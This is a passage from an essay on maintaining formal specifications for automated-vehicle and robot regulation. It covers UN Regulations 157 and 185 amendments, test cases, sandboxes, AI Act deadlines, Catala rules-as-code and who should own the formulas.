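Schrepel describes a larger failure of this kind. The 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their intended purpose, such as education or law enforcement. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write stories, produce software and help with a medical diagnosis, so lawmakers had to add a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Schrepel argues that they could do this only because the Act was still a draft.

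### Linking each clause to its formula and tests

A versioned specification has an entry for every clause of the rule. Each entry contains the clause's wording, the date it took effect, its formula, the definitions and assumptions behind the formula, and the reasons for any choice that the wording left open. When a clause changes, an engineer can look up its formula and every proof that uses it. The main burden is the time lawyers and engineers spend maintaining the entries for as long as the rule is in force.

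The links can break through simple numbering errors. Regulation 185 and its companion, Global Technical Regulation 26, share much of their text but number it differently, so paragraph 7.3.1.3 of the first corresponds to 5.3.1.3 of the second. In November 2026 the UN group responsible for both proposed correcting an annex to the global regulation that referred to paragraphs 6.3.1.1, 7.3.1.13 and 8.3.1.6. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the right numbers were 4.3.1.1, 5.3.1.13 and 6.3.1.6. The first digit of each wrong number is two too high, so somebody probably copied the numbers from Regulation 185. A lawyer would soon notice the error, but a program that followed the reference could attach a formula to the wrong duty. Identifiers that stay the same when paragraphs move would prevent this.

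In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement (GlobalAutoRegs). Elsewhere, the requirements and assessment provisions use different wording for what may be the same thing. A clause-by-clause table could have exposed the gaps before the vote in June, although people would still have had to decide how to fill them.

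The cases that lawyers and engineers used to test the original formula can form a shared set to rerun after each amendment. Beforehand, lawyers mark which answers should change:

| The car drives on while a person is | Old British rule | New British rule |
|---|---|---|
| Already crossing | Violation | Violation |
| Waiting at the kerb to cross | No violation | Violation |
| Walking along the pavement, not crossing | No violation | No violation |

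Engineers then run the new formula on all the cases. A formula that treats everyone on the pavement as waiting to cross gets the first two right but the third wrong, because it would make a car stop for every passer-by.

Running the tests takes almost no effort, but agreeing on the correct answers can be slow, especially when the rule uses "should" instead of "must". A test set covers only situations that somebody thought of, and if the same person wrote the formula and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Incident reports are a good source of new cases because they can include situations nobody anticipated.

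### Regulation 157's speed extension

The 2022 amendment raised the speed limit for automated lane keeping from 60 to 130 km/h, and several other requirements depend on that limit.

| Requirement | What changes above 60 km/h | What happens to the old evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | The limit rises to 130 km/h | It still covers cars that stay below 60 |
| Forward detection | The minimum range rises from 46 to 150 metres at 130 km/h | The manufacturer has to show the longer range |
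| Cut-ins | The formula is the same, but closing speeds can be higher | Proofs have to cover the higher speeds |
| Following distance | National rules replace the UN table | Each country may need its own formula |

The detection range has a simple explanation. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, a car with a half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s² stops within

0.5 × 36.1 + 36.1²/(2 × 5) ≈ 148 m

so a range of 150 metres is just enough. A manufacturer whose sensors reach 100 metres can't use the full new limit, however good its braking proof is.

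The cut-in rule is easier to overlook because its wording didn't have to change. Suppose a slow van moves into the lane at 50 km/h in front of a car at 130. They close at 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, and the system has to avoid a collision if the gap is more than

0.35 × 22.2 + 22.2²/(2 × 6) ≈ 49 m

Under the old limit, the closing speed could never exceed 60 km/h. An algebraic proof that works for every closing speed still holds. But if the manufacturer used a tool to verify a neural network for closing speeds up to 60 km/h, that result no longer covers the van. A program that flagged only clauses with changed wording would miss this, so the specification also has to record which clauses use the maximum speed.

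At 60 km/h, the UN table requires a following distance of 26.7 metres. If an engineer used the formula that Maierhofer and colleagues wrote for German motorways for higher speeds, with their braking values, the required distance at 61 km/h would fall to about 6 metres. The car could speed up slightly and close most of the gap without violating its specification. Each rule may be defensible separately, but the combination makes no sense. Two test cases, one on each side of 60 km/h, would expose the problem.

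The amendment was optional for manufacturers, so cars limited to 60 km/h needed no action. German authorities approved Mercedes-Benz's system for 95 km/h in December 2024, almost two years after the new limit took effect. The extension also left regulators with two versions of the regulation to maintain. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the UN working party had to adopt further changes, on safety management and on using the system in several territories, for both the original regulation and the amended one.

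### When an amendment tightens the rule

A stricter rule can put existing cars in breach. Suppose the UN raised the braking figure in the cut-in formula from 6 to 7 m/s². At a closing speed of 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the system would become responsible for every cut-in with a gap of more than

0.35 × 11.1 + 11.1²/(2 × 7) ≈ 12.7 m

instead of 14.2 metres. What a manufacturer has to do at this closing speed depends on its old proof:

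- If the proof shows that the car needs at most 12 metres, the car already complies and the engineer only has to record that.
- If the proof shows only that 14 metres is enough, the car may comply, and the engineer has to verify it against the new threshold.
- If tests show that the car really needs 13.5 metres, it doesn't comply.

In the last case, updating the car to react a tenth of a second sooner would save 1.1 metres, which is enough. If the delay is already as short as the hardware allows, the car needs better brakes or a restriction on where it may drive. The manufacturer has to repeat this for other closing speeds, because a car can pass at 40 km/h and fail at 80.

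A transition period gives manufacturers time for such work. A planned UN rule on emergency braking is to include night tests with pedestrians. Its drafters agreed on entry into force in September 2028 and transitional provisions until 2030 or 2031, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Two or three years is reasonable for a new sensor or brake but generous for a software change. Waymo, for example, updated its whole fleet within months of its school-bus error. A regulator could set a short deadline for the parts of an amendment that software can satisfy and a longer one for the parts that need new hardware.

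A long transition period puts the public at risk, because cars that the regulator now considers inadequate remain on the road, and a pedestrian can't tell which version of the rule an approaching car follows. A short transition period may force manufacturers to rush their proofs or withdraw cars that are still safer than the human drivers who would replace them.

When a rule is revised, the regulator has to say which version an update to an already approved machine must meet. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its duties apply, unless their design later changes significantly. This spares manufacturers from redoing old work, but it also gives them a reason to leave their products unchanged. For example, a delivery robot might lose its exemption if the manufacturer replaced an outdated detector with a better one. The regulator could reduce this incentive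 by letting manufacturers correct safety faults without losing the exemption, and by giving the exemption an end date.

### Trying a rule in a sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority lets a few companies try a product under supervision, often relaxing some of the usual requirements. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids administrative fines but is still liable for any damage it causes. Schrepel values sandboxes as controlled experiments that can reveal innovations the ordinary rules would suppress.

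A sandbox can also test a draft specification. The delivery robots in the trial could follow the existing rule while a monitor checked their behaviour against the proposed formula and recorded each case that would have broken it. Lawyers would then decide whether each case was a real violation. If ten robots each made 500 crossings a day for 60 days, the monitor would check 300,000 crossings. If there were no false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be below about one in 100,000 crossings with 95 per cent confidence, provided the crossings were typical and independent.

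Lawyers would also need to examine a sample of the crossings that the formula accepted to look for missed violations, including any missed because a premise is never true.

Supervising a trial takes a lot of staff time for a small number of machines. Companies that volunteer are likely to have better engineers than those that don't, so a rule that works in the trial may be too hard for the rest of the industry. Participants that have designed their products around the relaxed requirements may then press the authority to keep them. An end date and a published test plan make that harder.

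### Guidance and amendments for Regulation 185

The UN is already revising the material around Regulation 185, although the regulation is not yet in force. Its guidance document sets the legal text beside explanations and examples in a table, and is meant to explain the requirements without adding obligations (GlobalAutoRegs). According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), it should also help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules consistently. The table would be a natural place to add a column of formulas and test cases.

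The drafters dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes at one meeting in July 2026. The UN vehicle forum had the draft guidance before it at its session of 16 to 20 November, but the drafters' timetable set adoption for March 2027. If the regulation takes effect in January as expected, authorities will have to apply it for about two months using draft guidance.

Guidance is faster to revise than the regulation, but a small edit to it can affect a formula just as much. Regulation 185 forbids a car from disrupting traffic unreasonably. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed replacing "prevent normal interaction" with "allow normal interaction" in the guidance on that rule. It wanted to make clear that a car may join from a slip road or wait at a turn, even if other drivers then have to adjust their speed. An engineer who had formalised the duty as "no other driver ever has to slow down for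 the car" would need a new formula, even though the regulation would not have changed. The versioned specification therefore has to track the guidance as well as the law.

The UN group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with draft texts due by January 2028 and January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). The topics include remote assistance, driving systems that consist of a single AI model, and "system updates and thresholds". The first meeting of the new phase starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026.

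The work on update thresholds matters most for machines that change, because a threshold could determine when an update needs a fresh assessment. The group has not decided what form the threshold should take. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" for vehicles, which would regulate training data, model development and change control through the manufacturer's own procedures. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to reapprove models after updates (GlobalAutoRegs).

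Relying on audited procedures would let manufacturers correct faults quickly, but it would give a verifier nothing to prove about the car. A limit on behaviour, such as a maximum reaction delay of 1 second, would give the verifier something to prove because it defines a set C of permitted versions. The UN could use both, setting limits for properties that engineers can measure and relying on audited procedures for the rest.

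On this timetable, regulations change more slowly than software. The forum adopted Regulation 157's speed extension in June 2022, and it took effect the following January. If the January 2028 draft follows the same schedule, it will apply from about January 2029, two years after Regulation 185 starts to apply. A car updated monthly would get about 24 new software versions in those two years.

The two global texts could also come to differ. The European Commission (2025) says that the forum can amend UN Regulations by a qualified majority of the countries present and voting, but can change Global Technical Regulations only by consensus. One country could therefore block an amendment to the global regulation after a majority had passed the same amendment to Regulation 185. A manufacturer that sold the same car under both would then need two specifications.

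New rules can also require changes to older ones. A Council of the EU document lists 97 existing UN regulations that the forum might modify in June 2026, at the same session where it adopted the automated driving rules. Not all of those changes concerned automated driving, but several regulations on braking and steering needed amendments to clarify how they apply to it (GlobalAutoRegs). An engineer who maintains a specification for one regulation therefore has to track changes to many others.

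### Planned adaptive regulation

All these mechanisms depend on somebody deciding that a rule needs to change. Planned adaptive regulation builds that decision into the rule from the start. The regulator commits to reviewing the rule and arranges to collect the evidence the review will need. The political scientists Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for such programmes in American health, safety and environmental regulation in 2010 and found few.

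A regulator knows least about a new technology when it first writes the rules. Waiting for certainty leaves people unprotected, but fixing the rules permanently makes early guesses permanent too. A planned review lets the regulator act early and correct mistakes later. The revision can be discretionary, with officials considering the evidence and deciding, or automatic, with a value changing by a published formula. Automatic revision is easier to combine with proofs, because a manufacturer can verify its machine for every value the formula could produce, but it is riskier if the data used in the formula are wrong.

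Schrepel's proposals follow the same approach:

- separate the essential parts of a law from those that an agency can change quickly;
- collect data continuously, in a form that computers can process;
- allow several bodies to start a review, and not only the Commission;
- give an expert body the job of recording what each revision achieved.

He suggests reviewing technical annexes every year, operational provisions every three years and the core of a law every five. At each review, the regulator would have to propose a change or justify keeping the rule. Countries that together have at least 35 per cent of the EU's population could also demand a review, and crossing some measured thresholds would trigger one automatically.

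The eight EU laws fall well short of this. Nearly all set dates for review, but Schrepel finds that only the AI Act and the Chips Act, a law on semiconductors, define proper indicators for judging whether the rules work. National authorities can advise but can't formally start a revision. The review clauses of the Chips Act and the Cyber Resilience Act don't provide for the Commission to propose amendments based on the review.

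A review trigger based on a measured rate can be set off by chance when the sample is small. The example car's safety case assumed that people step out too late at 100 crossings in a million. Suppose the regulator promises to review the rule whenever the observed rate reaches twice that. In a sample of 10,000 crossings, one late step is expected and two would trigger the review. Even if the assumption is exactly right, there is a 26 per cent chance of two or more. In a sample of a million crossings, it would take 200 late steps to trigger the review, and the chance of a false trigger is negligible. The regulator should therefore specify how much data a trigger requires and provide a separate route for emergencies.

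Evidence that scheduled reviews actually change rules is limited. Schrepel's comparison covers what the laws provide for, not what their reviews have achieved, and many of the reviews are not yet due. The first review of the Cyber Resilience Act, for example, is due in 2030. The AI Act's first major revision, in 2026, came from a general campaign to simplify EU law, not from the Act's own review clause. Regulation 157's speed extension did not result from a periodic review either.

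American air pollution rules have a longer record of periodic review. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. In 2006 it cut the daily limit, in 2012 it cut the annual limit from 15 to 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and in 2020 it changed neither. In 2024, after a new administration reopened the 2020 decision, it cut the annual limit to 9.

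Scheduled reviews can therefore lead to changes or to decisions to change nothing. But the first review took nine years instead of five, and environmental groups repeatedly sued to enforce the deadlines. The last cut resulted more from an election than from the review schedule. Air pollution standards are also easier to review than rules for driverless cars, because a microgram of particles was the same amount in 1997 as in 2024, whereas a vehicle may be updated dozens of times before a study of its safety is finished.

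### The AI Act's deadlines

The EU recently had to choose between a fixed date for applying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and a date that depends on whether the supporting material is ready. The duties were to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone systems and from August 2027 to AI that serves as a safety component in products under other EU laws, but the harmonised standards that would show manufacturers how to comply were running late.

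In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties apply six months after it confirmed that adequate standards and guidance were available for stand-alone systems, and twelve months after for AI in products. Without that confirmation, the duties would still have applied from December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Lawmakers dropped the confirmation requirement and kept those two dates as fixed start dates. Parliament approved the package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In its announcement of the vote, *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament said the delay was meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

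The case for the Commission's proposal is that a manufacturer can't sensibly prepare evidence before it knows what assessors will accept. It might spend a year proving a robustness property and then find that the standard requires a different one. A link to readiness could also have protected the public sooner if the standards had been finished early.

A fixed date is easier to plan for. Under the Commission's proposal, a small company might have had only six months' notice of a duty that took it a year to meet. The link would also have let the people writing the standards influence the start date, and some of them work for companies that would benefit from a delay. Both versions had the same final dates, so the lawmakers gave up the chance of an earlier start in exchange for certainty about when the duties begin.

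That certainty is worth less if lawmakers move the date again, as they did with the fixed date of August 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which no postponement can fix. Someone who thinks the duties are justified could instead object that the delay makes the public wait longer for their protection.

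A reasonable compromise for formal specifications would be to fix the date when the legal duty starts and set earlier deadlines for the formula, the test cases and the list of acceptable tools. If the formula were late, the duty would still start on time, and manufacturers could show compliance with tests and other evidence until the formula was ready.

### The objection from legal certainty

People and companies need to know what the law requires of them. A manufacturer may take three years to design a car, and a rule that changes every year could make the design unlawful before the first car is sold. Frequent revision also gives officials more chances to favour one company, or to change a rule because of a single widely reported crash.

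Schrepel takes this objection seriously but answers that legal certainty requires people to know the extent of their obligations, not that the obligations stay the same. If a law states when reviews happen, what triggers them and who decides, companies can prepare. He compares this with traffic lights in Amsterdam that adjust their timing to the cyclists and cars waiting, which road users can obey without knowing how the timing works.

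The comparison is only partly convincing. Unlike a cyclist, who needs to know the colour of the light now, a car designer needs to know what the rule will be in three years. The designer can't infer the regulator's decision from the date of the next review. A published range for each adjustable value is more useful, because the designer can prove compliance with the strictest value in advance. Regulators can also group all but emergency amendments into one release a year.

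Frequent changes are hardest on small companies, which have few lawyers and probably no verification specialists. Schrepel replies that outdated rules also cost money and that the law can give small firms exemptions, simpler forms and more time. Simpler forms are harmless, but an exemption from a braking requirement would be hard to defend, because a small company's robot can injure a pedestrian as badly as a large company's. A regulator could help more by publishing the revised formulas, the test cases and a free tool to run them.

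### The risk that rules shrink to what is easy to prove

Regulators who revise a rule and its formal specification together may start to prefer duties that verification tools can check. Suppose a regulator finds that manufacturers can prove how quickly a car stops after detecting someone, but not that it detects everyone. At the next revision, the regulator could keep the first requirement and drop the second. A car could then provably comply with the rule even if it failed to detect people in wheelchairs.

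Even officials acting in good faith can feel pressure to delete a requirement in Regulation 185 that has no matching assessment. Writing a new assessment may take a year, while deleting the requirement takes an afternoon. Manufacturers have reason to support the deletion, and a shorter rule with a proof for every clause looks more rigorous than a longer one with gaps.

Authorities can enforce some rules without formal proof. They can use statistical tests for a detection requirement, and a general duty like the one in Regulation 157 lets them act against a danger that no formula covers. The usual objection is that a vague duty protects nobody if no authority can enforce it. This is a fair concern, since a manufacturer can argue for years about whether its car drove "considerately".

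Regulators could also make the shrinkage visible by publishing the reason whenever a revision removes or narrows a duty, and saying whether the duty was unnecessary or merely hard to check. They could also compare the specification with reports from vehicles in use. If 40 of 50 serious incidents in a year involved cars that had satisfied every formula, the formulas would not cover most of what hurts people, even if every proof was correct. The next revision should then begin with those 40 incidents, whether or not current tools can prove anything about them.

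## Deciding who writes and maintains the formal specification

A formal specification needs an owner with the authority to correct it and the money to keep it up to date. If nobody appoints one, the job tends to fall to the programmer. *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) describes this in software that automates legal decisions. The computer can't reason about the law, so the programmer has to make the program match the law's letter and intent. Tax and benefits agencies have used such programs for decades, and their experience is useful to anyone deciding who should write specifications for cars and robots.

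### Rules as code in France

Rules as code means translating legislation into a program a computer can run. The French tax authority has to turn about 3,500 pages of tax law into an amount due for each taxpayer, according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022). Its income tax program uses M, an in-house language from 1990. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) reports that the program had grown to 80,000 lines of M and 6,000 lines of another language, and that only a handful of experts could audit it. The tax authority had full control of the program but struggled to maintain it, which *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* attributes partly to the old language and partly to a loss of competence.

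Computer scientists and lawyers designed Catala, a newer programming language, to follow the structure of statutes. A statute usually states a general rule and adds exceptions later. American tax law, for example, lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and another removes the exclusion for anyone who used it for a different sale in the previous two years. In Catala, each piece of code stands beside the paragraph it translates, and exceptions override the general rule wherever they appear. If two exceptions of equal rank apply to the same case, the interpreter reports a conflict and shows where both are. The interpreter could expose a contradiction like the one between Germany's merging rules, but only if somebody ran a case to which both rules applied.

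Merigoux and colleagues tested Catala on French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. Their program was about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. In the cases they compared, it gave the same results as the official online simulator. They then read the simulator's source code, part of an open project called OpenFisca, and found a mistake. The income cap for these benefits does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories, but OpenFisca had no such exception. The project corrected the error after the researchers reported it.

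The researchers also proved that the main steps of Catala's compiler preserve a program's meaning, after discovering that the first theorem they tried to prove was false. The proof doesn't show that the programmer understood the statute, so translating it into code still requires a lawyer.

In French agencies, legal staff traditionally wrote a detailed description in ordinary language, and programmers worked from that, often without looking at the statute. The descriptions left so many gaps that programmers spent hours on the phone to the lawyers. With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work through the text together. Under the Catala guide, the lawyer decides what the program does and the programmer writes the code. The process is slow, with four two-hour sessions covering about 15 per cent of the American section on home sales, although that part contains the section's most commonly used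 exceptions.

Merigoux and colleagues also showed Catala code to 18 law students who had never programmed. After a two-hour course, seven said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of the seven noticed a bug the researchers had planted by replacing a ≤ with a ≥. The researchers called this very encouraging after such a short course, but a regulator might worry more about the five who missed the bug. With so few people, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 71 per cent. Two test cases, one on each side of the limit, would have exposed the bug, so lawyers should approve test cases as well as code.

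Another group studied French housing benefits. They had no access to CRISTAL, the program that calculates the benefits, so they rebuilt the calculation from the law and interviewed the officials who draft it. Their paper, *Rules, Computation and Politics*, identifies three kinds of choice that developers make without anyone noticing: imprecision, simplification, and making part of the rule invisible. The group also found that errors in published legal texts are a normal part of administrative work, and that nobody has an overview of a whole area of law. An engineer who formalises a traffic rule should therefore expect to find mistakes in the rule itself, and needs to know whom to tell.

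By March 2026 the Catala team had carried out two proofs of concept, one with the family benefits fund and one with the tax authority (Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026)). These show that the method can handle real legislation, but they don't show what it costs to maintain a national system through years of amendments.

### How machines differ from tax returns

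A benefits program receives a family's income and number of children as entries on a form, whereas a car has to work out from camera images whether somebody at the kerb means to cross. The benefits program also produces a single amount, so if two programs disagree, at least one has an error. Two cars can drive differently and both obey the law, so a difference between them doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

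Unlike a collision, a mistake in benefits can be corrected later, but it can still be serious. After failed attempts to modernise the French military's payroll, some families received a payment of 3 cents.

Responsibility is also divided differently. A benefits agency interprets the law, runs the program and is responsible for the result. With cars, the regulator interprets the law and the manufacturer writes the software, so the formula has to be usable for testing programs its author has never seen. Catala's guide urges caution about automating anything other than tax and benefits. A rule on stopping distance is fairly close to a tax calculation, but a duty to drive "considerately" is not.

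### Four possible owners

The regulator, a standards body, each manufacturer, or an independent public or research body could write the specification.

| Owner | Expertise | Independence | Who pays | Speed | Public access | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Strong in law, often weak in formal methods | High, unless it depends on industry for data and staff | Taxpayers or licence holders | Slow if each change needs consultation | Usually free | To courts and the legislature |
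| Standards body | Strong in the product | Depends on who can afford to attend | Participants and buyers of the standard | Often several years | Often paid | Mainly to its members |
| Each manufacturer | Best knowledge of its own machine | Low | Every company separately | Fast | Usually confidential | Liable for the machine |
| Independent body | Often strong in formal methods | High while its funding is secure | Public budget or grants | Fast to draft, but cannot adopt | Usually free | Weak without a legal mandate |

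Manufacturers already write and maintain much of the formal specification, because a general duty such as the one in UN Regulation 185 leaves them to choose the formulas. They can adapt a formula as soon as their product changes, but each manufacturer may define "sufficient distance" in a way that suits its own car. An assessor then has to judge every version separately.

Standards bodies can agree on one version, but they have been slow to deal with systems that change. In *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2023) examined driving standards that international organisations had published or reconfirmed between 2016 and 2022. Only seven provided for updating a certified vehicle without repeating the whole certification. This gap exists despite the large number of standards. Fisher and colleagues counted nearly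 900 ISO standards for the automotive sector, and noted that regulators never use many existing standards.

An independent body can have the right skills and still lack authority. In 2014 beta.gouv.fr, a French government incubator, launched Mes Aides, an open-source website that let residents estimate which benefits they could claim. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) reports that the government absorbed the site into a broader platform in 2020 after internal disputes over authority. A research group that publishes a formula for a braking rule could also lack authority, since no assessor has to accept the formula.

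The work can also be divided according to the parts of the claim M, E ⊨ S. The regulator is the natural owner of S, because S states what the law demands, which only a public authority can legitimately settle. The manufacturer has to own M, because it knows how the machine works and changes the machine every month. E needs contributions from both the manufacturer and the public side. The manufacturer can measure its brakes, and a public research body could collect and publish data on how often people step out late. An independent body could also draft S for the regulator, as long as an official with legal authority approves each formula and remains responsible for it.

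### When the formula and the law disagree

The consequences of a mistake in the formula depend on whether it is a binding part of the law, an accepted means of compliance, or an aid with no legal force. For example, the formula might mention only people already crossing at a junction, when the rule also covers those waiting at the kerb. Or it might require a car to stand still for three seconds at a stop sign, when the law requires only that it stop.

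| Status of the formula | It omits people at the kerb | It demands three seconds | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding text that replaces the wording | The car may drive past them | A two-second stop is illegal | The legislature, or an agency with delegated power |
| Accepted means of compliance | The car's compliance is open to challenge | The manufacturer can show compliance another way | Its author, while the regulator can withdraw acceptance |
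| Non-binding aid | The car breaks the law | The manufacturer can ignore it | Its publisher, at any time |

A binding formula gives manufacturers the most certainty, but any mistake in it becomes legally binding too. One published formula for Regulation 157's following distance was missing a zero, which harmed nobody because the formula was in a research paper. If the same mistake had been in a binding annex, every car covered by the regulation would have had to keep the wrong distance until the authorities corrected the formula.

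Lawmakers could also make the wording and the formula equally binding. EU courts already face a similar problem, because EU laws exist in 24 equally authoritative language versions. When the versions differ, judges look at the purpose of the law. If they did the same with a formula, they might interpret it in a way that its symbols don't support, and manufacturers' proofs would then be about a different rule from the one the court applied. A law that includes both wording and a formula should therefore state which prevails.

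When a formula is an accepted means of compliance, the regulation's wording prevails and the formula is a convenient way to satisfy it. The power to correct mistakes may be split between institutions. If an EU harmonised standard is inadequate, the Commission can end the presumption of conformity by withdrawing the standard's reference from the Official Journal, but it has to ask the standards body to rewrite the text. Manufacturers that relied on the old formula in good faith then need a deadline for new evidence, unless the danger is serious enough to stop their machines at once.

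This middle status suits most formulas for machines because it lets a manufacturer rely on a proof without making the formula the final test of what is safe. Binding status makes sense for simple, measurable limits such as a maximum speed. A new formula could start as a non-binding aid, so that engineers can find its mistakes before anyone's approval depends on it. However, small companies may treat it as official anyway, and would bear the legal risk if it were wrong.

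### The skills of regulators and engineers

A regulator that owns a specification has to understand it. Smith (2022), in *Inside the Pyramid*, contrasts an aircraft propeller, which has a well-defined list of hazardous effects, with automated lane keeping, which has none. Regulators of autonomous systems need to know what to ask about how well a machine interprets its surroundings, and be able to challenge the answers. Smith, who works for a technology company, argues that this takes new skills, especially in machine learning.

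Regulators have sometimes borrowed expertise in formal verification. In 2010 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, asked NASA to help investigate whether faulty electronics had made Toyota cars accelerate unexpectedly. NASA's engineers examined the software with tools that included SPIN, a model checker, and found no electronic fault that explained the cases. NASA had the skills because it had used SPIN on its own spacecraft, including the Mars Exploration Rovers, as Woodcock and colleagues (2009) describe in *Verification & Formal Methods*. The investigation took about ten months, which is reasonable for a major inquiry but too slow for systems that are updated monthly.

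In the late 1980s, Canada's nuclear regulator doubted the software that shuts down the reactors at Darlington, Ontario, and hired the computer scientist David Parnas as an adviser. Engineers then wrote one set of tables for what the software was required to do and another for what the code did, and compared them. Wassyng and Lawford (2003), in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods in an Industrial Project*, draw on thirteen years of work on these systems. They note that researchers blame the slow adoption of formal methods on weak tools, awkward notation and a lack of realistic examples. At Darlington, they adapted academic notations until industrial engineers would accept them. A regulator could likewise publish its specification as tables that both lawyers and engineers can read, along with the underlying temporal logic.

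Surveys of practitioners find similar obstacles:

- In the early 1990s, Stephen Austin and Graeme Parkin analysed 126 questionnaires. Most respondents used formal methods to write specifications and prove things about them, and few used them to verify programs.
- Woodcock and colleagues collected data on 62 industrial projects. In 92 per cent, participants reported better quality. Three times as many reported saving time as losing it, but about half reported no effect on time or gave no data.
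- In 2020, Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol published a survey of 130 experts in formal methods. More than two thirds said that engineers' lack of training limited adoption.
- In the same year, Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler reported on 216 practitioners and researchers. Many intended to use formal methods more and considered them useful, but they found them hard to use. The main difficulties were large systems, skills and education.

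People who dislike formal methods are less likely to answer such surveys, and companies are more likely to describe projects that went well, so the favourable figures probably overstate the benefits to a typical manufacturer. The complaints are more convincing because they come largely from people who support the methods. The surveys also predate today's AI tools, which can write proofs and whole verifiers. Training in proof techniques may now matter less, but a regulator still needs someone who can tell whether a formula expresses the law.

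None of these surveys set out to measure how many regulatory staff can read a formal specification. The nearest recent evidence is a forecast from a 30-person workshop in June 2024, reported by Farrell and colleagues. Participants expected that it would take significant time to convince regulators and for regulatory frameworks to catch up. The research plan in the report lists templates for presenting evidence as achievable within ten years and "broad regulatory acceptance" as more than twenty years away. Almost all the listed participants came from universities and research institutes, and none came from a regulator, so the forecast reflects how researchers see regulators. Yet if Regulation 185 takes effect as expected, authorities will have to assess driverless cars under it from early 2027.

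Farrell and colleagues also want a common specification framework for developers, regulators and verification tools. Assessors would then have fewer notations to learn. Regulators could pool their experts, so that a specialist in one country reviewed formulas for several others. But they would still have to recruit those specialists, and manufacturers can usually pay more.

### Access to the text

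Outsiders can correct a specification only if they can read it. In the two French benefits studies, researchers found the missing exception in the family benefits simulator because its source code was public, but those who studied housing benefits could not inspect the program itself.

Standards bodies often sell their documents. The full twelve-part ISO 26262 costs well over 1,000 Swiss francs, and a company may need dozens of other standards. This expense is minor for a car maker but significant for a start-up, and it deters road-safety groups or mathematicians who only want to check a formula.

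The EU court's 2024 ruling weakened the case for keeping such texts behind a paywall. The Commission had denied Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know access to the standards to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to find out what the law requires of a product. It did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards or order standards bodies to publish everything free of charge. Public.Resource.Org had won a related American case against ASTM and other standards bodies in 2023, when an appeals court held that non-commercial posting of standards that are part of the law was fair use.

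Neither ruling covers a standard that an assessor merely accepts, and a formal specification may start out that way. The regulator can avoid the problem by allowing a specification to be accepted only if its formulas, definitions and test cases are published free. Standards bodies would object that sales fund their work, so a government that wants free standards may have to replace that income.

### Industry influence and small firms

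Smith observes that ambiguity about what is "safe enough" leaves room for innovation, but also for lobbying and even industry's "capture" of the rules. A formal specification removes some of that ambiguity from individual approvals, which makes it more valuable to influence the people who write it. In the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, for example, assuming that the car behind brakes harder can halve the required gap. A committee could make that change in a table of constants that few outsiders read.

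Manufacturers still have to take part, because they have the data and know what their machines can do. Kusnirakova and Buhnova describe how a UN working group developed its method of validating automated vehicles with experts from OICA, the international organisation of vehicle manufacturers. This shows that the industry had influence, but not that the method favours it over the public. A clearer sign of bias would be a constant in the specification that always matches what a committee member's weakest product can do, or a requirement that only the largest companies can meet.

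Regulators can require the committee to publish the evidence for every constant and name the employers of the people who chose it. The EU also helps fund organisations that represent consumers and small businesses in standards work. They can comment on European standards, but only national standards bodies can vote on them. Under the AI Act, the Commission can write common specifications itself if standards bodies fail to deliver adequate standards. This gives it some leverage, though it would need many of the same experts.

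Small firms would gain most from a shared public specification. Suppose writing and maintaining it takes six specialists at €150,000 a year each, or €900,000 a year in total. If 30 manufacturers share the cost equally, each pays €30,000. If they instead pay a levy on each machine and sell 300,000 machines a year, the levy is €3 per machine, and a start-up that sells 200 delivery robots pays €600. If the start-up had to employ two specialists of its own, it would pay €300,000, or €1,500 per robot.

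The levy is also risky, because it makes the specification team's budget depend on the industry's sales and because one wrong formula would affect every manufacturer at once. The regulator could pay a second team to formalise the rule independently and compare the results, much as Merigoux and colleagues compared Catala with OpenFisca. That would raise the levy to about €6 per machine. The two teams would also need separate legal advice, because a lawyer who advised both could lead them to misread the rule in the same way.
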